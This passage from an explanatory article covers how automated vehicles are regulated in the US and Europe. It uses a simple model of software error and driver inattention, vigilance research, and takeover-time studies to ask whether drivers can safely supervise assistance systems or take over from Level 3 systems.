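The government is also paying $5 million over three years for a partnership with an affiliate of SAE International to develop performance standards. Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety, a campaign group, objected that this was no substitute for binding federal rules, according to the Eno Center for Transportation's *Autonomous Vehicles Regulatory Landscape Update*.

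### California's three permits

The federal government does not check how well automated vehicles drive before release, so the requirements depend largely on the state. California's Department of Motor Vehicles issues a separate permit for each of three stages.

| Permit | Who is watching | Main evidence from the company |
|---|---|---|
| Testing with a safety operator | A trained person in the driver's seat | Earlier tests under controlled conditions, operator training, and $5 million of insurance or an equivalent |
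| Driverless testing | Remote staff with a link to the car | A defined operational design domain, a statement that the car can drive there without a person, training for remote staff, and a plan for dealing with police and firefighters |
| Deployment | Remote staff for a driverless car, or a fallback user at Level 3 | A summary of testing, including miles and collisions, and a statement that the company is satisfied the car is safe for public roads |

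To deploy the vehicle, the company must also certify that the automated driving system can't operate outside its domain and that the vehicle records data before a crash. A robotaxi company also needs permission from the state's Public Utilities Commission before it can charge passengers.

California's stages require a company to show some experience with an operator in the car before it removes the operator, and they let the state ask questions while someone is still in the car. However, the state does not run its own driving test of the vehicle, and most of the evidence is the company's records and its own judgement that the car is ready.

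State permits matter most after a safety failure, because the state can withdraw them. In October 2023, California suspended the driverless permits of Cruise, a robotaxi company owned by General Motors, after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian in San Francisco. The federal regulator, NHTSA, can demand a recall, but it can't suspend a federal operating permit for an ordinary car with an automated driving system (ADS), because no such permit exists.

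California amended its rules in April 2026. According to the Eno Center for Transportation, the amendments changed the requirements for data reporting and emergency response, including the plans companies must make for emergency crews. They also made automated freight possible on the state's roads, as the previous rules excluded automated vehicles over 10,000 pounds (about 4.5 tonnes). The Teamsters, a union that represents many lorry drivers, has sued the department and other state agencies, alleging that they did not properly analyse the economic and human harms of automated trucks.

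### Texas asks for a declaration

Texas has no such sequence of permits. A 2017 law allowed vehicles to operate without a driver if they had insurance, registration and a recording device, and could obey traffic laws. It also barred cities from adding their own rules. For years, a company could start a driverless service without state approval.

Since May 2026, Texas Senate Bill 2807, passed in 2025, has required companies to get authorization from the Texas Department of Motor Vehicles before carrying passengers or goods commercially without a human driver. The company declares that its vehicles can obey traffic law, comply with federal law and reach a safe stop if the automated driving system fails. It must also have a plan for emergency crews. The state can suspend or restrict the authorization if the vehicles endanger the public.

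This gives Texas a way to stop a dangerous service, but it requires little proof of competence before the service starts. Compliance with federal standards adds almost no proof, because those standards barely cover driving. The state therefore relies mainly on the company's own statement that the car can drive lawfully. In California, a company must go through two testing stages before it makes a similar declaration about safety.

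A company can choose where to launch its service. The Cybercab started in Austin, and Avride started in Dallas. Washington DC, by contrast, still requires a driver in every automated vehicle, though its council held a hearing in July on a bill to create permits for commercial services.

### Bills in Congress

Congress has not passed a general law on automated vehicles. As of December 2026, the most important proposal for passenger vehicles is the SELF DRIVE Act, which Representative Bob Latta introduced in February. According to PolicyRisk's *SELF DRIVE Act of 2026* (2026), the bill's central duty is to prepare a safety case for each version of an automated driving system before sale or import. The case would cover the hardware, software, operational design domain, hazards, required competencies and cybersecurity. The Department of Transportation would have until 30 September 2027 to write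 the detailed rule.

The manufacturer would have to make the safety case available to regulators, according to Sidley's *Members of Congress Propose a New Bill to Regulate Autonomous Vehicles*. This duty is weaker than the one under European type approval, where a company can't sell until an authority has accepted its evidence. It would still be a large change from current federal law, which doesn't require manufacturers to write a safety case. The reference to each version also matters because Waymo's school bus fault arrived in a software update, though much would depend on whether the rule counted every such update as a new version.

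The bill would stop states from banning automated passenger vehicles, which is one reason it has divided Congress. In February a House panel advanced it 12 to 11. Smart Cities Dive (2026) reports that Debbie Dingell, the bill's Democratic co-sponsor, withdrew her support and voted against that draft, though she still predicted that the parties would eventually agree.

The BUILD America 250 Act, a separate transport funding bill, contains a federal framework for automated trucks and other commercial vehicles. It too relies on a safety case led by the manufacturer, and it would let the federal trucking regulator override certain state rules. Automated school buses and vehicles carrying hazardous materials would still need a person on board. *Petitions Push Democrats to Ditch Dangerous New Transportation Bill* (Wilson, 2026) reports that the House transport committee approved the bill in May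 with only two votes against, but that it had not become law by 18 November. Campaigners want the Democrats, who won the House in November, to abandon it. Rick Larsen, the committee's likely next chair, has said he will not start from scratch.

Two other bills address narrower problems. The Motor Vehicle Modernization Act would give NHTSA one year to decide on an exemption, and it passed the House Energy and Commerce Committee 48 to 1, according to Fleet Maintenance's *House committee advances Motor Vehicle Modernization Act, which includes R2R provisions* (2026). The AV Emergency Response Coordination Act would require a hotline that answers emergency crews within 30 seconds and make fleets obey an order to leave an area within two minutes. Any bill that does not become law before this Congress ends in early January will have to be reintroduced.

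### The dispute over self-certification

Manufacturers argue for self-certification partly on the grounds that it gives them certainty. If a standard sets a maximum stopping distance, an engineer can measure the distance and know whether the car passes, without waiting for an official's opinion. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation objects to vague wording in the draft UN rules for the same reason.

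The other main argument is speed. Zoox waited about ten months for a decision on its exemption, and NHTSA itself calls its traditional process inadequate for deciding ADS applications promptly. A developer may issue many software updates in that time, including corrections for dangerous faults. If each update needed approval, cars might keep those faults during the review. Supporters add that delay leads to more deaths if automated vehicles crash less than people do, and Bloomberg Government's *House Panel Moves Bill to Let More Autonomous Vehicles Hit Roads* (2026) quotes a Republican supporter who made this argument. An industry group representing Waymo and carmakers has backed the SELF DRIVE Act.

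Safety groups answer that the public bears the risk while the company judges its own work. In testimony for the Center for Auto Safety, Brooks (2026) objected that a draft of the SELF DRIVE Act would allow commercial deployment without "even minimal safety evaluation by federal authorities", weaken crash reporting, and remove accountability to state and local governments. These objections reinforce one another, because a regulator that does not examine vehicles before release needs especially good information afterwards.

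The manufacturers have the better argument about brakes, where an objective standard exists and NHTSA can check the result. That argument does not extend to driving, because there is no federal driving standard yet. For example, an engineer at Avride could not have looked up how often its cars were allowed to veer towards the next lane. The argument about lives also assumes that the vehicle is safer than human drivers, which a check before release is meant to test.

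A competency standard would remove part of this disagreement. The manufacturer could test each new version and certify the result without waiting for approval, while NHTSA repeated a sample of the test cases on cars it had obtained itself. Safety groups could still object that the company grades its own test, but the passing score would be public, and a false certificate would be a violation that NHTSA could prove without waiting for a pattern of crashes.

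## Can a driver supervise a system that rarely fails?

The law allows a driver assistance system to make driving errors that would disqualify a driverless car, because the supervising driver is supposed to correct them. But a driver who almost never sees an error gets little practice at correcting one, and has less and less reason to watch for the next one.

### Errors and misses

A simple model separates the car's part in a crash from the driver's. Let *f* be the rate of dangerous errors, meaning errors that would end in a crash if nobody corrected them. Let *m* be the share of those errors that the driver misses or corrects too late. Then:

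crashes per mile = *f* × *m*

In a hypothetical example, a system makes one dangerous error every 10,000 miles, and its driver misses 1 per cent of these errors. The maker then changes the software to make errors ten times rarer.

| | Dangerous errors (*f*) | Share missed (*m*) | Crashes per million miles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old software | 1 in 10,000 miles | 1% | 1 |
| New software, driver equally alert | 1 in 100,000 miles | 1% | 0.1 |
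| New software, driver less alert | 1 in 100,000 miles | 10% | 1 |

If the driver relaxes enough to miss 10 per cent of the better software's errors, the car would crash as often as it did with the old software. If the driver misses 20 per cent, it would crash twice as often.

A driver can miss at most 100 per cent of a system's errors, so at some point the software is good enough that the driver no longer matters. Michigan's drivers have about 3 crashes per million miles. A system that made a dangerous error less than once in 333,000 miles would beat that rate even if its driver missed every error. The danger is greatest before that point, when the system is reliable enough that people stop watching but not reliable enough to be safe unwatched.

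Because the model's crash rate under supervision is *f* times *m*, many combinations of the two give the same rate. The three systems below all have one crash per million supervised miles.

| Dangerous errors | Share missed | Crashes per million miles with the driver removed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 miles | 1% | 100 |
| 1 in 100,000 miles | 10% | 10 |
| 1 in 500,000 miles | 50% | 2 |

Only the third system would be safer than Michigan's drivers if nobody supervised it, and the crash record alone cannot show which of the three a manufacturer has built.

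One real case is in the Netherlands, where the vehicle authority RDW approved Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised) in April 2026. *Dutch RDW goes fully transparent on its Tesla FSD Supervised approval process* (Alvarez, 2026) reports that by June RDW had counted 24 million kilometres (about 15 million miles) with no relevant incidents. If Tesla's reports caught all such incidents, the 3/*r* rule gives 95 per cent confidence that they happen less than once in 5 million miles. This is a good early result for Dutch drivers and the software together, but, as EVXL's *Dutch Minister Backs RDW On Tesla FSD* (2026) points out, it does not measure the software alone.

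The model treats all errors alike, although a driver has far longer to correct a slow drift than a sudden swerve. It also assumes that the errors left after others are fixed are no harder to catch, but developers probably fix the obvious ones first, so *m* could rise even if drivers stayed just as alert. It ignores crashes that a driver causes by intervening wrongly, and crashes that the system prevents when the driver would have made a mistake. A fair evaluation of an assistance system would compare all crashes that occur with it to those of the same drivers in the same cars without it.

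### Why attention fades

Psychologists described this problem long before cars could steer themselves. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) is mainly about industrial plants, where an operator watches automatic controls and takes over when something goes wrong. Bainbridge argued that a designer who tries to eliminate the operator as unreliable still leaves the operator the tasks the designer could not automate. One of those tasks is checking a machine that the company installed because it does the job better than the operator.

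Bainbridge drew on vigilance experiments indicating that even a highly motivated person cannot maintain effective visual attention for more than about half an hour when very little happens. She concluded that people can't do the basic job of watching for unlikely faults, so automatic alarms have to do it. Making the operator keep a written log doesn't solve this, because "people can write down numbers without noticing what they are".

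Two of her other points apply to driving. Skills fade without use, so the person who takes over may be out of practice when the task is unusually hard. The most successful systems, which seldom need a human, may therefore require the most training, yet private motorists usually get none. Automatic control can also hide a fault by compensating for it until the situation is beyond recovery, so she wanted automatic systems to "fail obviously".

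A car that has not detected a stationary vehicle ahead gives no sign of the failure, because it keeps cruising as it would on an empty road. If the car is travelling at 70 mph and normally brakes at a comfortable 3 m/s², it would usually start braking about 163 metres from the obstacle. A driver who brakes at 6 m/s² needs about 82 metres to stop, plus 41 metres for a reaction time of 1.3 seconds. That leaves only about 40 metres, or another 1.3 seconds, for the driver to realise that the car should have begun braking and hasn't. Someone driving manually does not have to wait to see whether the car will brake.

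The comparison with a control room is imperfect. A road is more interesting to watch than a dial, and motorists can already drive, whereas an operator may barely understand the plant. But an industrial process may allow several minutes to work out what is wrong. Bainbridge thought failures that unfold within a few seconds required a reliable automatic response. If that was impossible and the consequences of failure were unacceptable, she thought the process should not be built. Strauch, in a later review also called *Ironies of Automation*, judged the problems she described "still unresolved".

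Drivers who overtrust a system come to believe that watching it is hardly necessary, whereas loss of vigilance affects even those who are trying to watch. Ordinary experience encourages overtrust. Someone who drives 10,000 miles a year with a system that makes a dangerous error once in 100,000 miles has about a 90 per cent chance of seeing no such error all year. If the system errs once in 10,000 miles, the chance is 37 per cent. Most drivers of the better system would therefore see no evidence in a year that it needs supervision, even if it would crash three times as often as a human driver when unsupervised.

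In 2022, the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American insurers, published a survey of about 600 regular users of three driver-assistance systems. Among users of General Motors' Super Cruise, 53 per cent said they were comfortable treating their cars as self-driving, compared with 42 per cent for Tesla's Autopilot and 12 per cent for Nissan's ProPILOT Assist. People who choose different cars may differ in how readily they trust technology, so the survey cannot show that the systems' design caused the differences.

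### What drivers do in practice

Field studies and track experiments both help to estimate the driver's part of the model. Field studies record how people behave over weeks in real traffic but seldom capture a dangerous error. In track experiments, researchers stage an error and count how many drivers fail to correct it.

For the IIHS study *Disengagement from driving when using automation during a 4-week field trial*, Reagan and colleagues (2021) lent cars to 20 volunteers in Massachusetts and filmed them for a month. Half of them had a Volvo with Pilot Assist, which keeps the car in its lane and at a set distance from traffic. After a month, these drivers were more than twice as likely to show signs of disengagement, such as using a phone or taking both hands off the wheel, as when they first got the car. Once used to the system, they were more than 12 times as likely to have both hands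 off the wheel as when driving manually. The sample was small, and a driver with free hands may still be watching closely. The increase over the month is more informative than the exact ratios, since a short test with new users would have missed it.

The best evidence that drivers can look at the road without attending to it comes from *Automation Expectation Mismatch*, which reports test-track experiments by Victor, Tivesten and colleagues (2018). They had 76 people supervise a highly reliable car for about 30 minutes. The car then failed to respond to an object in its path, either another car or a bag of rubbish. Reminders had kept the drivers' eyes on the road and their hands on the wheel, but 21 of the 76 (28 per cent) still hit the object while looking at it. Explicit instructions about the system's limits did not prevent these crashes either. The researchers concluded that the drivers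 had seen the object but had not understood that they needed to act, because they expected the car to deal with it.

The experiment measured the model's *m* directly, for the first error after half an hour of perfect driving. With 76 people, the plausible range for *m* is roughly 19 to 39 per cent. If *m* were 28 per cent on the road, a system would have to make fewer than one dangerous error in about 93,000 miles to stay below 3 crashes per million miles. That figure is very uncertain, because drivers on a closed track may have felt safer than they would in traffic, and some may have doubted that a bag of rubbish was worth braking for. But it is hard to dismiss the finding that more than a quarter of drivers with their eyes on the hazard still hit it. That matters because most driver monitoring checks only where the eyes and hands are.

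### What cameras and hand sensors detect

Manufacturers use three main kinds of sensor to check that the driver is supervising.

| Sensor | What it detects | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Steering force | The driver turning or resisting the wheel | A hand that rests still on the wheel, or a driver who steers while looking elsewhere |
| Touch | A hand in contact with the wheel | Where the driver is looking |
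| Cabin camera | Head position, direction of gaze and closed eyes | Whether the driver has understood what is in view |

A camera monitors attention more directly than a sensor that detects hands on the wheel, because a person can hold the wheel while reading a message. It can also detect sleep, if it works. Popa (2026) reports in *Lawmaker demands federal action after 43 Tesla drivers were filmed asleep* that a US congressman asked NHTSA in September 2026 whether Tesla's monitoring works, after people had filmed 43 Tesla drivers asleep at the wheel. The films suggest that the monitoring sometimes misses sleeping drivers for a while, but nobody can calculate how often it fails without knowing how many drivers it woke or stopped.

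No sensor in ordinary cars measures attention itself. UNECE's *UN Regulation No 171* (2024), the UN's rules for driver assistance systems, states that monitoring cannot yet directly assess "cognitive disengagement". A camera would have classed all 21 drivers who crashed in the track experiment as attentive.

### Do alerts and lockouts help?

Alerts change what drivers do with their eyes and hands. In a study the IIHS published in 2024, 14 people who were new to Tesla's Autopilot each drove a Model 3 for a month. They covered more than 12,000 miles with Autopilot on and received 3,858 attention warnings, or about one every three miles. Roughly half of the warnings came when the driver had at least one hand on the wheel but was not moving it enough for the sensor. Drivers usually responded quickly, but over the month they learned to satisfy the alerts rather than to supervise the system. They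 looked away and took both hands off the wheel more often around the time of a warning, and they let go again sooner afterwards.

A lockout is a stronger safeguard than an alert because it temporarily stops the worst supervisors, those who ignore repeated warnings, from using the system. It does not stop a driver who answers every alert promptly while thinking about something else. In March 2024 the IIHS rated the safeguards of 14 assistance systems on criteria that included whether they monitored the driver's eyes and hands, how quickly their alerts escalated and whether they used lockouts. It rated one acceptable, two marginal and eleven poor. The ratings are based on what researchers consider good practice, and the institute has not shown that cars with better ratings crash less.

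NHTSA investigated Tesla's Autopilot and concluded that the system's controls on driver engagement were too weak for what it allowed drivers to do. The agency reviewed 956 crashes and analysed 467 of them in detail. In 211 of these, the front of the Tesla hit a vehicle or obstacle when an attentive driver would have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe. For 109 crashes, the records allowed investigators to estimate how long the hazard had been visible, and in 59 of them it was at least five seconds. NHTSA linked foreseeable misuse of Autopilot to at least 13 fatal crashes.

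These numbers cover only crashes, so *m* cannot be calculated from them. Drivers may have corrected thousands of similar errors that were never reported to NHTSA. But the numbers show that drivers missed many easy cases, in which they had far more time to react than the second or two that a sudden swerve allows.

Tesla recalled about 2 million cars in December 2023 and updated their software with more prominent alerts, extra checks on whether the driver was engaged, and suspension from Autopilot for drivers who repeatedly failed those checks. In April 2024 NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the recall was adequate. Its reasons included crashes in cars that already had the update, and that owners had to opt in to part of the remedy and could easily reverse it. Even a good safeguard would not prevent every crash, so the later crashes don't prove that the update had no effect. To measure how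 much it helped, NHTSA would need the crash rate per mile on Autopilot before and after the update, adjusted for the roads on which people used it.

Drivers who supervise partial automation may be taking on a harder task without a safety benefit in return. IIHS research on Nissan and BMW cars, also published in 2024, found no convincing evidence that partial automation prevented crashes beyond what features such as automatic emergency braking already did. ETSC's *Letter to Minister on FSD Supervised* (2026) reports that the NTSB reached a similar view in March 2026 after its inquiry into the fatal BlueCruise crashes, describing the systems as primarily convenience features.

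### Regulation 171 and manoeuvres the car starts itself

UN Regulation No. 171 came into force in September 2024 and sets minimum requirements for approving driver assistance systems. The driver remains responsible while using them. The system must check that the driver's hands are on the wheel, or eyes on the road, or both. It must give distinct warnings when they are not, and stop the car if the driver does not respond. The approval authority audits the manufacturer's documents and tests the car on a track and on public roads, and the manufacturer must monitor the system in use.

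The regulation states, "The better the system, the more likely the driver is to trust", and warns that drivers may supervise less over time. It tells manufacturers to guard against foreseeable misuse and not to use marketing terms that national authorities consider misleading. UNECE also accepts that a system may have gaps in competence, and may not fully comply with every country's traffic rules, because it relies on the supervising driver to compensate. In the model's terms, the authority accepts a higher *f* on the assumption that *m* is low, while acknowledging that nobody can measure the driver's attention directly.

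In January 2026 a UN working party endorsed rules that go further. According to ETSC's *UN endorsement of new assisted driving rules* (2026), they let a system start manoeuvres such as overtaking without the driver's confirmation. Drivers may take both hands off the wheel on motorways but must keep their hands on it on all other roads, including city streets. The car checks that the driver is looking ahead. By November the revised regulation was known as the 02 series, and *Tesla Assisted Driving the FSD rebrand aims to unlock Europe* (Salisbury, 2026) presented it as a possible route to wider approval in the EU and Britain.

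Asking the driver to confirm a manoeuvre such as overtaking can improve safety, because the driver has to think about it before it starts and has some chance to check the next lane. If the car overtakes without approval, the driver must first notice that the manoeuvre has begun, then judge whether the gap is safe. But if requests are frequent, approving them may become a reflex, like filling in the operator's log in Bainbridge's plant.

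The European Transport Safety Council (ETSC), which campaigns for safer roads, opposes the extension. Its automation specialist, Frank Mütze, said that the rules blur the line between assistance and automation while the human remains "100% legally responsible" for whatever the car does. ETSC argues that a driver may look at the road without being ready to act, and the track experiment supports this. It also argues that Europe has no central agency to record and investigate crashes involving these systems. Without one, crashes caused by unready drivers might not be recognised as such.

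Regulators have given two replies. One is that the driver is responsible. Just Auto reports that an Estonian official gave this as the reason for approving Tesla's system despite worries about speeding, and that Denmark's road authority said drivers are fully responsible for keeping to speed limits. This reply establishes whom to blame in principle, though courts may disagree, but it is weak on safety. The threat of blame may motivate drivers, but in the vigilance research attention faded even in highly motivated people.

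The other reply is that good monitoring can keep drivers attentive. RDW says it examined Tesla's system for more than a year and a half, on its test track and public roads. It argues that "continuous strict monitoring" makes the system safer than other driver assistance systems. In the European version, sensors check that the driver's eyes are on the road and hands are free to take the wheel, though they need not touch it. A driver who is repeatedly inattentive temporarily loses access to the system.

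This argument is serious because demanding driver monitoring could outweigh the effect of better software. The IIHS findings on Autopilot do not refute it, since they came from a different system with weaker checks. But RDW compared the system with other assistance systems, and a system could be the safest of its kind and still leave people no safer than if they drove themselves with the emergency braking and lane-keeping that EU law already requires switched on. In April, ETSC asked in its *Questions regarding the Approval of FSD Supervised* what evidence shows a benefit beyond those features. It also asked how the car detects that a driver's hands are available, and whether one hand is enough.

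### Tesla's approval in Europe

According to ETSC's *Tesla approval pushes Europe towards a road safety cliff edge*, Tesla's system goes beyond what even the January rules would allow because it combines hands-off driving with manoeuvres it initiates itself in towns and on rural roads. RDW therefore used Article 39 of EU Regulation 2018/858, an exemption for new technology that does not fit the current rules. The Finnish transport agency Traficom explains that the applicant must show at least an equivalent level of safety. The first approval is valid only in the country that grants it, but other member states may recognise it. Approval for the whole EU requires a vote in a committee of member states.

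The evidence behind the first approval has been disputed. Reuters reported in June that Tesla had given RDW safety statistics that independent researchers considered misleading, but the Dutch infrastructure minister declined to pause or reopen the approval, according to Gore-Langton (2026), in *Minister won't review Tesla self-driving cars despite concerns*. In its *Explanation of the type approval of FSD Supervised*, published after the minister had answered questions in parliament, RDW said it had also analysed driving data from Europe and collected its own. It compared Teslas using the system with recent Tesla models without it. This is much fairer than a comparison with all traffic, which includes older cars with fewer safety features, but it still leaves differences in who uses the system and on which roads. Popa reports that Tesla asked for the safety file to stay sealed, so outsiders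 cannot check how RDW dealt with these differences.

American evidence doesn't settle the matter either. ETSC told transport ministers in June that US authorities were investigating Tesla's software for running red lights and for failing to warn drivers when its cameras were degraded. RDW replies that the European and American versions are not comparable. If so, neither Tesla's American mileage nor the American investigations can show whether the European version is safe.

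European governments did obtain changes. Germany's transport ministry agreed in the autumn to back approval if the system could exceed the speed limit by no more than 10 per cent, Nedelea reports in *Tesla FSD Just Got The Green Light From Germany*. RDW approved the reduction from 50 to 10 per cent on 3 November, according to Afonso (2026) in *Tesla FSD Speed Margin Cut to 10% From 50%*. Braking distance rises with the square of speed, so a car travelling 50 per cent over the limit needs 2.25 times the braking distance it would need at the limit, compared with 1.21 times at 10 per cent over. At the higher speed, the supervising driver also has less time to notice an error.

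Jakobi lists further changes in *Tesla Assisted Driving*. The permitted excess returns to zero each time the car starts, the driver must hold the wheel at speeds above 130 km/h, and attention warnings come earlier. The European Commission nevertheless said that all parties considered technical changes necessary before EU-wide approval.

Tesla also renamed Full Self-Driving in Europe to Tesla Assisted Driving in October. The German transport minister had called the old name misleading, and Tesla said the new one would make clear that drivers remain fully responsible. The new name better describes the driver's job and may help buyers who have not yet used the car. It is less likely to affect people who have driven for months without seeing an error, since their trust comes from experience.

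By late November, 12 of the EU's 27 member states, including the Netherlands, had approved the system (Prior, *Tesla (NASDAQ*, 2026). Belgium, Denmark, Estonia and Lithuania were also among them. Finland recognised the Dutch approval on 10 November (EconoTimes, *Finland Recognizes Dutch Provisional Approval for Tesla Driver-Assistance System*, 2026), and Italy followed later that month. The Star's *EU postpones discussion to approve Tesla's self-driving tech* (2026) reported that the committee vote had been postponed from 1 December. It could now take place on 15 December. Approval needs at least 15 states with 65 per cent of the EU's population. If the committee rejects the system, the national approvals lapse after six months, according to Jakobi.

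France, which had been one of the strongest critics, announced on 4 December that it would vote in favour. Claims Journal's *France to Support Authorization of Tesla's Assisted Driving Technology at EU Level* (2026) reports that the French transport ministry has asked Tesla to monitor the system more closely on French roads. The value of that monitoring will depend on what Tesla must record. Crash counts alone give only *f* times *m*. If Tesla also recorded every driver takeover, and independent analysts used simulation to estimate which takeovers had prevented a crash, regulators could begin to estimate *f* and *m* separately and tell whether a clean record came from the software or from the people supervising it.

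## Can a driver who was allowed to look away take over in time?

The fallback user of a Level 3 car, unlike a supervising driver, does not have to notice the system's mistakes. The ADS must detect when it is reaching its limits, so the user may read or watch a film and only has to notice the takeover request.

The fallback user may also be less ready to take over than a bored supervisor, who has usually been facing the road. Someone who has been reading may not know how fast the car is going, which lane it is in or what is behind it, and may have a phone in one hand and both feet away from the pedals.

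### From the request to steady driving

Suppose someone is answering a message while their car drives itself along a motorway at 130 km/h. A chime sounds and a light comes on. The driver looks up, puts the phone down, takes the wheel and moves a foot to the pedals, which might take two or three seconds. They then have to work out why they have to take over, check for vehicles alongside and behind, choose what to do and steady the steering.

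Researchers usually measure takeover time from the request to the driver's first deliberate action, such as braking or steering. Zhang, de Winter and colleagues (2019) combined 129 studies in *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving*. Average takeover times in different test conditions ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds, with a mean of 2.72 seconds and a standard deviation of 1.45. Holding a device such as a phone added more than a second. Drivers were quicker in urgent situations and when they had already practised a takeover in the same experiment, but few motorists will have practised just before a real request.

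Drivers take longer to resume control when nothing forces them to hurry. In *Takeover Time in Highly Automated Vehicles*, Eriksson and Stanton (2017) had 26 people take over on a simulated motorway with no emergency. The median time was about 4.6 seconds for drivers with nothing else to do and 6.1 seconds for drivers who were reading, but individual times ranged from 1.9 to 25.7 seconds.

| Time since the request | Distance at 60 km/h | Distance at 130 km/h |
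|---|---|---|
| 2.7 seconds (average in the meta-analysis) | 45 m | 98 m |
| 6.1 seconds (median while reading, no emergency) | 102 m | 220 m |
| 10 seconds | 167 m | 361 m |
| 25.7 seconds (slowest driver, no emergency) | 428 m | 928 m |

The table assumes that the car keeps its speed. At 130 km/h, the car travels another 36 metres for each second the driver spends putting away a phone.

### A fast response can be a poor one

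Takeover time measures when a driver acts, which may be before the driver understands the situation. The simulator study *"Take over!" How long does it take to get the driver back into the loop?* (Gold, Damböck and colleagues, 2013) compared takeover requests made five and seven seconds before a hazard. Drivers given five seconds decided and reacted sooner but generally drove worse.

In *Driver Visual Attention Before and After Take-Over Requests During Automated Driving on Public Roads* (Pipkorn, Dozza and Tivesten, 2022), thirty participants rode in a car that seemed to drive itself but had a hidden human driver. Each received four takeover requests. They responded by looking away from the road, towards the instrument display. Their attention to the road ahead took more than 15 seconds to return to the level of ordinary driving, and in that time a car at 130 km/h travels over half a kilometre.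 The researchers concluded that drivers may take control before they are aware of a threat.

Steering can take longer still to recover. In a simulator study by Merat, Jamson and colleagues (2014), *Transition to manual*, drivers needed around 35 to 40 seconds to stabilise the car's position in its lane. They weren't necessarily dangerous for all of that time, since wandering slightly within a lane is usually harmless. But a driver who has to swerve five seconds after taking over would be attempting a difficult manoeuvre before their steering had recovered.

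### Why the slowest drivers matter most

The drivers most likely to crash may barely affect the average takeover time. If 99 drivers take over in 2.5 seconds and one takes 20 seconds, the average is only 2.7 seconds. A system that allowed everyone 10 seconds would give the first 99 enough time, but the last driver would need another 10 seconds.

In a large fleet, even rare failures happen often. If 10,000 cars each issue one takeover request a day, and 1 per cent of drivers do not respond in time, that makes 36,500 failures a year. Detecting drivers who have fallen asleep or climbed into the back seat would greatly reduce that number, while making the typical driver half a second faster would barely change it.

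Small experiments reveal little about drivers who fail to respond in time. If all 30 drivers in a test respond in time, the 3/*r* rule, where *r* is the number of drivers tested, shows with 95 per cent confidence only that fewer than about 1 in 10 would fail. Showing that fewer than 1 in 1,000 would fail takes about 3,000 drivers without a failure. No manufacturer can make every driver respond, so the car needs to be able to stop safely without the driver's help.

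### Ten seconds under Regulation 157

*UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) sets rules for systems that keep a car in its lane on roads that are closed to pedestrians and cyclists and have a physical barrier between opposing traffic. A system may drive at up to 130 km/h, but only up to 60 km/h if it cannot change lanes by itself to reach a safer stopping place.

The regulation distinguishes planned events, such as a motorway exit, from unplanned ones, such as roadworks or missing lane markings. For a planned event, the car must ask the driver to take over early enough that it can still stop before the event if nobody does. It must normally wait at least 10 seconds for the driver, and is meant to brake at no more than 4 m/s². At 130 km/h it would travel 361 metres during the wait and another 163 while braking, so the request has to come more than 500 metres before the exit unless the car slows down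 earlier.

A takeover request starts with a visual signal and a sound or vibration. Within 4 seconds the warning must get stronger and, if the car is moving, include vibration. The ADS keeps driving throughout. If the driver still hasn't responded, the car begins a safe stop with its hazard lights on. It can begin this stop immediately if a severe failure occurs.

For an unplanned event, the ADS must request a takeover as soon as it detects the event, which may leave the driver less than 10 seconds. If a car at 130 km/h detects roadworks 200 metres ahead, it will reach them in about 5.5 seconds unless it slows down. But the regulation also requires the ADS to be able to stop by itself for a stationary vehicle or a blocked lane, and to make an emergency manoeuvre if a collision is imminent. These requirements are the regulation's most important protection, because the takeover studies provide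 no evidence that a person who was reading could deal with a sudden obstacle.

The car must also check that somebody is available to take over. It sends a takeover request if the driver leaves the seat for more than a second or unbuckles the seat belt. It must also have detected at least two signs that the driver is available, such as blinking or deliberate head movement, within the past 30 seconds. Otherwise it gives a warning, followed by a takeover request within 15 seconds. Someone who falls asleep could therefore go 30 seconds before the first warning, another 15 before the request and 10 more before the car begins to stop. At 130 km/h, the car would travel about 2 kilometres in that time. The ADS is still driving during this time, so the delay is dangerous mainly if something else goes wrong.

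When a driver responds to a request by taking the wheel, the car must confirm that they are attentive before it hands over control. It can do this by checking that they are looking at the road or the mirrors, or that their head movements are directed mainly at driving. However, the track experiment with 76 supervising drivers showed that people can look straight at an obstacle without realising that they need to act. A driver who grabs the wheel and glances ahead may therefore end the system's protection before understanding the situation, even though ignoring the request would have led to a controlled stop.

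A controlled stop can itself be dangerous, because the car may stop in a motorway lane if it cannot reach a safer place. The two fatal BlueCruise crashes of 2024 both involved stationary vehicles. If drivers often respond late, controlled stops will also be common.

### The cars that went on sale

Few private cars have had Level 3 automation. In Germany, Mercedes-Benz obtained approval for its Drive Pilot system in December 2021 and began selling it the next year in the S-Class and the electric EQS. It worked on motorways at up to 60 km/h, and later at up to 95 km/h. BMW followed in 2024 with a system for the 7 Series called Personal Pilot L3, which was limited to 60 km/h.

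The German newspaper Handelsblatt reported in January 2026 that Mercedes was leaving Drive Pilot out of the revised S-Class because of high costs and low demand. The company turned instead to a driver assistance system that works on more roads but needs constant supervision. BMW reportedly planned to drop its system from the revised 7 Series as well. These decisions make the driver responsible for monitoring again, but they are not evidence that takeovers were unsafe.

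Drive Pilot went on sale in California and Nevada for 2024 models, for use at up to 40 mph. The revised S-Class comes without it in the United States too. General Motors has announced a system that would let drivers look away, starting with the Cadillac Escalade IQ in 2028.

China admitted two cars to a Level 3 pilot in December 2025. One was a Changan model for traffic jams in Chongqing at up to 50 km/h, and the other was an Arcfox model for expressways in Beijing at up to 80 km/h. Designated companies operate the cars, so admission did not put them on sale to private buyers. According to the online glossary *Automated Driving Roles*, China has since issued GB 44721-2026, a standard with safety requirements for Levels 3 and 4.

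### What Regulation 185 asks of the fallback user

UN Regulation No. 185, which is not yet in force, covers far more types of vehicle and road than No. 157. It is also less specific, so a manufacturer has to justify much of the timing in its safety case.

The new regulation calls a handover a "deactivation procedure". Before the ADS gives up control, the fallback user must be "suitably engaged", which in the adopted text includes touching the steering wheel and looking at "the driving task relevant area". According to GlobalAutoRegs, guidance proposed in April 2026 divides this area into zones that include the windscreen, windows, mirrors and instrument display. Looking at one zone may be enough, depending on the system and the situation. Participants in the public-road experiment looked towards the instrument display when they received a request, so a check that accepted that zone alone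 could pass someone who had not yet looked at the road.

The guidance would also have manufacturers test a range of likely users, not just engineers, and encourages them to explain how many participants they chose. But the European Commission's revision of a separate passage, on testing the fallback response, removed references to user numbers and to statistical methods for choosing a sample size. Since the slowest drivers are rare, the number of people tested is one of the most useful things an authority can ask about.

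### The October proposals

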